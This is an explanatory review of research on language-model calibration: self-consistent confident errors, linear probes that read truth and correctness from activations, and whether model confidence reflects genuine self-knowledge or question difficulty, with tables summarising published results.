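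A model can't make many of these errors on questions where it is semantically calibrated, because nearly all its unanimous answers to them have to be right. These errors should therefore be rare in base models and more common after post-training. Huang and colleagues provide the best comparison, although they measured confidence by the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, not by agreement. They asked five base models and their post-trained versions about 22,000 factual questions. The table shows the error rate among answers with at least 95% confidence, calculated from their counts.

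| Model | Base: near-certain answers | Base: share wrong | Post-trained: near-certain answers | Post-trained: share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,475 | 4% | 5,499 | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,935 | 3% | 6,908 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 3% | 5,592 | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,746 | 3% | 5,326 | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,831 | 4% | 8,788 | 23% |

The base models are wrong on 3% to 4% of their near-certain answers, about what their confidence implies. The post-trained models are near-certain two to four times as often, and wrong on a much larger share of those answers. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a near-certain error. In 68% of cases, the post-trained models repeated the false answer all ten times.

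Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51, close to chance, for post-trained ones. Farquhar and colleagues got 0.79 with post-trained models. Huang and colleagues say they took their repeated samples from the questions with near-certain errors, which may explain the difference, since agreement is least able to reveal those errors.

Other estimates vary with the model and the questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined errors on questions to which the model had the right answer, and found that between 10% and 40% of these errors passed the threshold for certainty. Ignorance therefore can't be the only cause of high-certainty errors. *HACK* (2025) found more of them at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, as one would expect, because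 sampled answers agree more often at lower temperatures.

Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 52%, so answers with strong agreement were only slightly more likely to be right. On 28% of the questions, everyone who tried the model got a confident wrong answer, even though they had written their own prompts. Nobody had recorded the exact version of the model, but a smaller repeat with a known version gave similar figures.

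Some of that agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. Ding found that the models partly favoured an option because of its position in the list. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that the accuracy of the majority answer in Ding's test fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled. If a model keeps choosing option C because of its position, grouping its answers by letter makes them look like agreement about content.

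Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones tend to be harder to detect. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 75 of 77 questions correctly on an official law-school admission test, and it gave the same answer in all five samples on 75 questions. Treating unanimity as 100% confidence would have overstated its accuracy on those unanimous questions by less than three points. But both wrong answers were unanimous, and GPT-5 got both questions with disagreement right, so checking for disagreement would have caught neither error. Two errors are too few to estimate a rate, but the strongest models also usually gave the same wrong answer in all five samples when they erred on a larger set of 1,037 questions.

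Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar trend in nine post-trained models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They call an error self-consistent if the model's top answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It was bound to do poorly on self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues had selected them for their agreement. P(True) is better evidence because they hadn't used it in the selection, and it also did worse on self-consistent errors in every comparison.

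Reasoning makes errors more alike as well. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, which allowed each model to be compared with itself. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model's five wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 30%. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for instance from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on one set of maths problems. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems on which both modes made at least two errors. But reasoning also made the models right more often, cutting the share of problems they got wrong more often than not from 37% to 14% on average.

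Researchers don't know what causes most self-consistent errors. If they came mainly from popular misconceptions, models trained on similar text should share them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This suggests that most of these errors are particular to one model, though a larger model would probably avoid many of a smaller one's mistakes anyway. But in Ding's smaller comparison of GPT and Claude models, the two smaller pairs chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

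Raising the temperature can reduce agreement among a model's answers to every question, but it can't separate a wrong answer from a right one if both started with the same probabilities. Changing the training might separate them. Huang and colleagues limited the gap that preference training can create, which cut near-certain errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that depends on both an answer's correctness and its agreement with the model's other answers. Such a reward requires someone to mark the training answers as right or wrong, because agreement alone can't show which are correct.

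## What do linear probes for correctness detect?

If a model gives the same answer every time, comparing its answers can't show whether they are right, but its activations might. Activations are the thousands of numbers that each layer of the model produces, and a linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of them to predict whether an answer is right.

### How to build a probe

*LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical recipe.

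1. Take a set of questions with known answers, and pair each question with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, preferably a mistake that the model itself has made.
2. Run each pair through the model and record the activations at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text.
3. For each layer, fit a logistic regression that predicts from the activations whether the answer is correct.
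4. Keep the layer whose classifier has the highest AUC on a second set of questions.
5. Test the chosen probe on a third set, which played no part in the earlier steps.

The model itself doesn't change. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives the formula for the probe, which in simpler notation is

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations, w contains one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only three activations, with weights of 0.5, −1 and 1 and a constant of −0.5. Activations of 2, 0 and 1 give a total of 1.5, which σ turns into a probability of 82%. Activations of 0, 1 and 1 give a total of −0.5 and a probability of 38%. A real probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit a few hundred examples perfectly by coincidence, which is why the final test needs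 new questions.

Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise log loss, so with enough examples the probe should be roughly calibrated on new questions of the same kind. But this calibration comes from the labels people supplied. Similarly, when Foster and Hart's method corrects an expert's weather forecasts, the calibration comes from the weather record.

A simpler method, called difference in means, subtracts the average activations for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones and uses the result as w. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, warn that the scores from such a probe aren't calibrated probabilities, even after σ maps them to values between 0 and 1. A score of 50% might mean that the model has no information about a statement, or only that the probe is bad at finding that information.

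The pattern these probes find comes from the model's training, not from the probes themselves. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Their probes for true and false statements about animals then had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

Researchers use probes to predict two things. A truth probe takes a complete statement, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and predicts whether it is true. A question-only probe takes a question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and predicts whether the model will answer correctly, before the model has written anything. Truth probes mainly provide evidence about inferential understanding, because researchers can test them on negated or combined statements. Question-only probes provide evidence about self-knowledge.

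### Truth directions

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) presented an early truth probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, that used activations from OPT-6.7B or Llama 2 7B. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning which words go with true statements on one topic. They reported that activations could reveal whether a statement was true, both for statements people supplied and for those the model wrote.

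Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a linear pattern in three Llama 2 models, using short, uncontroversial statements with a fixed form, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." When they plotted the two larger models' activations along the two directions of greatest variation, true statements separated from false ones. Probes could also transfer between topics. In these two models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. These topics have almost no vocabulary in common, so such a probe can't be relying on particular words.

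The probe could still be detecting likely text. On the Spanish statements, truth had a 0.95 correlation with the probability the largest model gave the text. To check this explanation, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes also did well on the Spanish statements, which makes the 95% less impressive. But they did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. The truth probes must therefore have detected something beyond the likelihood of the text.

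### The trouble with "not"

A probe can learn any feature that correlates with truth in its training examples. For example, the activations might reflect only whether a city and a country are closely associated.

| Statement | Closely associated? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | no | yes |

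A probe trained on the top two rows would classify both correctly and the other two incorrectly, so its AUC would be 1 on the plain statements and 0 on the negated ones. Negation is therefore a simple test of inferential understanding.

Early probes often failed to generalise. As Marks and Tegmark report, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's probes did not generalise to statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark found a similar problem with numbers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. One would expect this if the activations mainly reflected whether the first number was larger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions agreed.

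Adding negated statements to the training examples helps, because association no longer predicts truth when half the statements contain "not". Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on both plain and negated statements about cities generalised better, with most of the improvement on negated statements about Spanish words.

Bao and colleagues think the failures are due to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on every topic. They succeeded on four topics with Llama 2 13B and with Llama 3.1 8B, on five with Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with the post-trained version of that model. From Llama 2 13B's chat version onwards, the four types of probe they used gave similar results.

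Their test counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass while making many errors. But even weak success rules out a probe that relies only on association, since such a probe would score below 0.5 on negated statements. The trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but it comes from one family of models that differ in age and training as well as capability. Bao and colleagues also found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though they did noticeably worse with "or" in half the topics.

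### From one dataset to another

A probe can also fail on ordinary statements and answers if they come from a different source than its training data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and applied them to eight other datasets. They compared the probes with asking the model, Llama 2 7B Chat, whether each answer was correct. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

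| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Average accuracy on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82% | 54% |
| Difference-in-means probe | 77% | 51% |
| Asking the model | 63% | 63% |

The probes must have learned something specific to TruthfulQA. For example, if its true answers tended to be more cautious than its false ones, a probe that detected cautious wording would do well on TruthfulQA but not on other datasets.

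Training on a wider range of examples should remove such cues, since a feature that correlates with truth in one dataset often won't in another. Liu and colleagues tried this with 41 datasets and tested the probes on three kinds of task left out of the training. The difference-in-means probe was right 70% of the time, compared with 65% when they asked the model. For Mistral 7B the figures were 77% and 59%, and for Llama 2 13B Chat they were 74% and 73%. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of examples mattered much more than their number.

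Liu and colleagues see this as evidence for a universal boundary between true and false answers inside the model. The result is suggestive, but 70% accuracy leaves plenty of room for other explanations. Some misleading cues could also appear in many datasets. For example, GPT-4 wrote the false answers for several of them, while the true answers came from the original datasets, so a probe could gain accuracy by detecting GPT-4's style.

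A narrow set of clean examples can also be enough to train a probe, at least with a newer model. Bao and colleagues trained a probe on simple factual statements and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, 55% of which were right. The probe gave 80% of all the answers a probability above one half of being right, and 64% of these were right, so only about 20% of the answers it rejected were right. Its rejections were therefore more reliable than its acceptances.

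### Statements about places that don't exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on a third kind of statement, which they call "neither", such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Both names are invented, so a model can't have learned whether the statement is true. They used 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

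They let the usual probes withhold judgement. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turned each score into a set of plausible labels, and they counted a statement as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". The probes still frequently and confidently called the invented statements true or false, and transferred poorly between the three subjects.

An accurate probe can give confident scores where the model has no relevant knowledge. The labels make this problem harder to notice. People can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false by checking a map, but the model may never have learned anything about Bissau. The probe then learns from the labeller's knowledge as well as from the model's activations.

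Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with three outputs (true, false and neither) that uses the activations at every token of a statement instead of only the last. It outperformed the older probes and transferred better between subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, though they would be if truth and falsehood were the two ends of a single scale.

This doesn't show that the models recognise that a statement lacks a truth value. The "neither" output might only reflect that the invented names are unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements may not represent ordinary ignorance well, and suggest testing facts that emerged after a model's training.

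### Predicting success before there is an answer

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels. Training an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged, so this method shows what a model can learn to predict, not only what its activations already contained.

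The results for their largest model show how well P(IK) transferred to new tasks. They trained one version only on trivia and another on the first four tasks in the table.

| Test | AUC (trivia only) | Brier score (trivia only) | AUC (four tasks) | Brier score (four tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
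| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K maths problems | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

Discrimination can transfer to a new task even when calibration doesn't. The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems in nearly the right order, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, so its Brier score was much worse than its AUC would suggest. On the last-word task, it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

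P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. The model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which US state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. On maths problems, useful hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it. P(IK) can't depend only on how obscure the question is, because it changed while the question stayed the same. But misleading hints also raised P(IK), so the model was not checking them fully.

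In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a question-only probe without changing the model. They recorded six models' activations at the end of each question, let the models answer, and took the difference between the mean activations for questions answered correctly and incorrectly. They trained the probe only on trivia and compared it with the percentage confidence the model stated when asked, and with an "assessor", a classifier that received the question from a separate text-processing model and had no access to the activations. The table gives the average AUC over the six models, calculated from the paper's results.

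| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K maths problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor did slightly better than the probe on trivia, so on familiar kinds of question the wording alone reveals a great deal about whether a model will succeed. The probe did much better on most of the new subjects, which suggests that the activations contain information about the model's chances of success that is less tied to trivia. But none of the methods worked well on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps.

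A correctness probe might be detecting how familiar a name is. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, the probe scored Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein highest. It also gave a high score to A. A. Milne, a famous writer whose birth year the model got wrong by a decade, and a low score to the film-maker David Keith, whose birth year the model got right. A probe for fame would produce the same pattern, and it would often predict correct answers because models have seen more text about famous people. These are a few extreme cases, so they can't show how much of the probe's success comes from familiarity.

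Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt told them to answer. The probe's scores were lowest on these questions, below its scores on questions the models attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that their direction also captures a kind of confidence.

A probe can predict success in maths if it learns from maths problems. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict whether models solved maths and coding problems. For a small maths model that always gave its most likely answer, the probe's average AUC over three maths datasets was 0.84. A classifier that used word counts from the problem, with more weight on rare words, scored 0.64, and problem length scored 0.61. But for one general-purpose model in the same test, problem length scored 0.73 and the linear probe scored 0.68.

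The linear probes predicted correctness less well when a model reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on the maths tests rose from 87% to 92%, but the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, since a model that has to work out an answer often can't predict it beforehand. But a non-linear probe still had an AUC of 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may have been there in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

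A question-only probe can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question, because its input is the same for both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to avoid this problem by recording activations after the model, Ouro, had started writing but before it stated its answer. Ouro passes text through the same layers several times. Across all questions, a probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than a classifier given only the words written so far. Among answers to the same question, the probe scored 0.655 and the word classifier 0.611, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of what the probe detected may therefore have been about the question rather than the particular answer.

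### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a perfectly accurate probe might detect information that has no effect on the model's answers. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change.

Marks and Tegmark asked models to label statements about Spanish words as true or false. While a model processed a false statement, they added a truth direction to its activations, scaled so that the probe would treat the average false statement like the average true one. For true statements, they subtracted the direction. A score of 0 means this had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or labelled true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it normally labelled false ones. The table gives scores for the model with 13 billion parameters.

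| Training examples | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction learned from statements about cities could reverse the model's judgements about Spanish words. This is much stronger evidence than probe accuracy that the model uses the same representation of truth to judge both topics.

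The two city probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, yet one had about five times the effect of the other. Marks and Tegmark suggest this can happen because weights that predict truth well need not match the way the model represents it. Suppose truth raises one activation, while another feature, such as sentence length, raises both that activation and a second one equally. Logistic regression will subtract the second activation from the first to cancel out length, which improves its predictions. But moving the activations in that direction also lowers the second one, which a change in truth would not do.

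The probes in the last row of the table, trained on likely and unlikely text, were inaccurate on many true and false statements, but their direction still changed the model's answers substantially. A direction can therefore affect a model's judgements about truth without representing truth. The close link between truth and likelihood in the Spanish statements may explain this effect. Marks and Tegmark also note that their simple statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

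Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a stricter test. They changed the activations just before the last part of a statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct ending relative to a random one. The comparison separates an effect on truth from a general disturbance. Across all 16 models and three subjects, the average effect (on a different scale from the scores above) was 0.44 for their own probe's "true" direction and 0.16 for the difference-in-means direction. An older probe designed to handle negation reached 0.41, although it transferred badly between subjects.

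Some signals that probes can read have no such effect. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) studied a probe that estimates a maths problem's difficulty from activations recorded before the model starts reasoning. Surface features of the problem explained about half of the variation in the probe's scores. In a preregistered test, the researchers pushed a Qwen model's activations along the probe's direction. The probe's readings in later layers changed, but the model's reasoning didn't get longer or shorter. The model may use some other signal of difficulty, or none at all.

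In Ouro, the activations often indicated the correct option even when the model went on to choose a wrong one. Researchers trained a probe on the activations to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. The probe had presumably learned to find the correct option because most of the answers in its training data were right.

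A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth or success in a form that is easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a scientist can tell from the widths of a tree's rings which years were dry, and can check the estimates against weather data, but the tree doesn't use the rings to regulate its growth. To show that a model uses the information, someone has to alter it and find that the model's behaviour changes.

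## Does confidence reflect self-knowledge or the difficulty of the question?

A language model whose predictions of its own success are calibrated may be detecting whether it has stored the facts it needs, or judging how hard the questions would be for anyone. A teacher can often do the latter, predicting which exam questions a new class will find hard before meeting any of the pupils.

### How to tell the explanations apart

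Under the definition in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. Suppose a model reports that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training data included many examples of its own failures at this, the report doesn't count as introspection, because another model could draw the same conclusion from those examples.

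Binder and colleagues suggest two tests for confidence. The first is to train a model to predict its own success on one kind of question, then test it on a very different kind. A rule such as "questions about dates are hard" probably won't work on the new questions, but the model's access to its own state should. The second is to compare the model with an outside observer, after training both on the same record of the first model's right and wrong answers.

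Models tend to fail on the same questions, which complicates the comparison between them.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 60 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 |

If models A and B both succeed or both fail on 80 of 100 questions, someone who predicted that A would do the same as B on every question would be right 80 times, so B's knowledge of itself would be a good substitute for A's. Only the 20 questions on which the models differ can show whether A has information about itself that B lacks.

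### A shared scale of difficulty

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) compared the confidence of 20 models on six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming. The newest included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before each question, the researchers asked the model whether it could answer, yes or no.

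Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden scales behind many correlated answers. On general knowledge, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models' answers mostly reflected the same order of difficulty, but the models differed in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. One scale also dominated for academic subjects and law, but less strongly. The mathematics and programming results were more complicated, and Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory because the data violated an assumption of the method.

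A shared scale doesn't rule out self-knowledge, since models find many of the same questions hard. Moran and Whiting therefore compared the models in pairs, checking whether a model that said it could answer a question did better than one that said it couldn't. They measured this with a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the more confident model always did better and 0 if confidence made no difference. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for the harder mathematics set.

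Even these small correlations can be explained without self-knowledge. If a strong model answers yes to everything and a weak model often answers no, the strong one will usually do better on the questions where they differ, even though neither model's answers contain any information about particular questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the correlation disappeared on five of the six benchmarks.

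The exception was the easier mathematics set, where the signal came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it. Attempting a problem can give a model evidence about its ability, but that evidence doesn't come from introspection.

Moran and Whiting's method could miss some self-knowledge because they took only one yes-or-no answer from each model, at a temperature of zero. A model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure would both say yes. In a smaller analysis, they asked a model the same question about its confidence 20 times and used the share of yes answers. They compared this share with the average confidence of all the models and with a simple classifier trained to predict correctness. The classifier used features of the question and of the model's reasoning about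 its confidence, such as the number of times it wrote "maybe" or "guess". The table gives the AUC of each method for some of the models they tested.

| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
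| Mathematics (easier set) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The group average predicted a model's success at least about as well as the model's own prediction did. But averaging 20 models cancels out their individual quirks, so a model could have some information about itself and still predict its success less accurately than the group. The classifier's results suggest that the models' reasoning often contained information that their yes-or-no answers left out.

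In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether an answer would be correct, rather than just asking them to. Llama 3 70B was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether it would answer academic questions correctly, and Qwen2.5 72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was 78.2% accurate. These similar scores are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they appear, because Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

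Xiao and colleagues found that when the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged their correctness more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. They also trained a small model on the combined records of eight models. It predicted Llama 3.1 8B's successes with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a version trained on Llama's record alone. If success depended mainly on each model's peculiarities, the other seven records should have helped much less.

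The same problem affects probes and other methods that predict a model's errors from its internal state. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimated how much of these methods' success came from cues in the question. It found that, after allowing for these cues, the model's own contribution was much smaller than earlier work had suggested.

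### Questions that divide the models

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) focused on questions that one model got right and another got wrong. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes to predict each model's success from either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

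On the full tests, a model's own activations did not reliably predict its successes better than another model's activations did. Gemma 2's activations were often the best predictor of the other models' successes. But on factual questions where two models' results differed, a model's own activations consistently predicted its successes better than the other model's did. This advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and tended to grow in later layers, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts. On mathematics questions, there was no advantage even where the models' results differed.

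This contrast makes sense. The facts a model has stored depend partly on accidents of its training, which an outsider can't infer from the question, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself.

But the factual advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC on trivia questions when averaged over the layers. The reported figures imply that a model's own activations predicted its success with an AUC below 0.6, not far above chance, on the questions where the two models had opposite results. The test may also exaggerate the advantage, because Ashuach and colleagues selected those questions. When the other model's activations correctly indicate that it will succeed, the first model has failed, so they are misleading as a guide to the first model's success. Still, this is some evidence that models contain information about their own knowledge that an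 outsider lacks.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for introspection concerns models' ability to predict their own responses, true or false. Binder and colleagues asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts they had not yet answered. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model, along with other models, on 30,000 examples of that model's behaviour. The table gives their accuracy on new kinds of prompt.

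| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

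The models also became better at predicting the probabilities of their own answers, although their training examples contained only the most likely behaviour and no probabilities. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a calibrated prediction of the second letter would give "a" 70% and "e" 30%. In a test of this kind, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23 points to 9 after Llama was trained on its own behaviour. A different model trained to predict Llama's behaviour was still off by 21 points.

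In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, without telling it about the change. Its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35% of the time and the old behaviour 22%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out internally what they would say, then finding the second letter of that response. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of a story's main character, since a model can't compose a whole story internally before writing its first word.

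A model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia could correctly predict that the second letter of its answer will be "y" without knowing that the answer is wrong. Binder and colleagues note that predicting one's own correctness is different because it depends on facts outside the model. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether early models predict their own correctness better than other models do, and Binder and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed but generally positive.

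Even for behaviour, a model's advantage in predicting itself has limits. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answers under pressure, such as a user asking "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same data, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar tie between two 8-billion-parameter models trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own or each other's answers.

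*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Models differ in their training data and habits, so it may be hard to train one to imitate another. Llama could therefore predict its own answers better than GPT-4o can simply because it already produces them, without monitoring itself. A stricter test compares a model with another that has almost the same internal knowledge. The researchers did this with 21 open models, using questions about grammar and likely wordings, and found no sign of introspection. However, they gave the models no special training, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before training.

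Newer evidence also favours privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict those models' behaviour more than explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of the models could have drawn on reasoning they wrote before answering, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which doesn't write any.

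### Following accuracy or consistency

Yax and colleagues asked what their ten open models had learned from training to predict their own success. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, a model's accuracy was the probability it gave to the right option. They compared this with output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose option A is correct.

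| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |

Before training, the percentages the models stated had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but confidence was now measured from the output of a probe trained along with the model instead of a number the model wrote. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information that was already in the activations but missing from the stated numbers.

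The trained confidence followed different things on different tests. The table gives its correlations for one model, Qwen3.5 9B.

| Test | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model's confidence mostly reflected how consistently it chose the same answer. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option, and never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, the model predicted its accuracy almost perfectly, even on problems it consistently got wrong.

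Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembled the training. The arithmetic test used new types of problem that were similar to those in training, while the medical test covered separate specialities, such as ophthalmology. Confidence also followed consistency when models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or science. Across nearly 39,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

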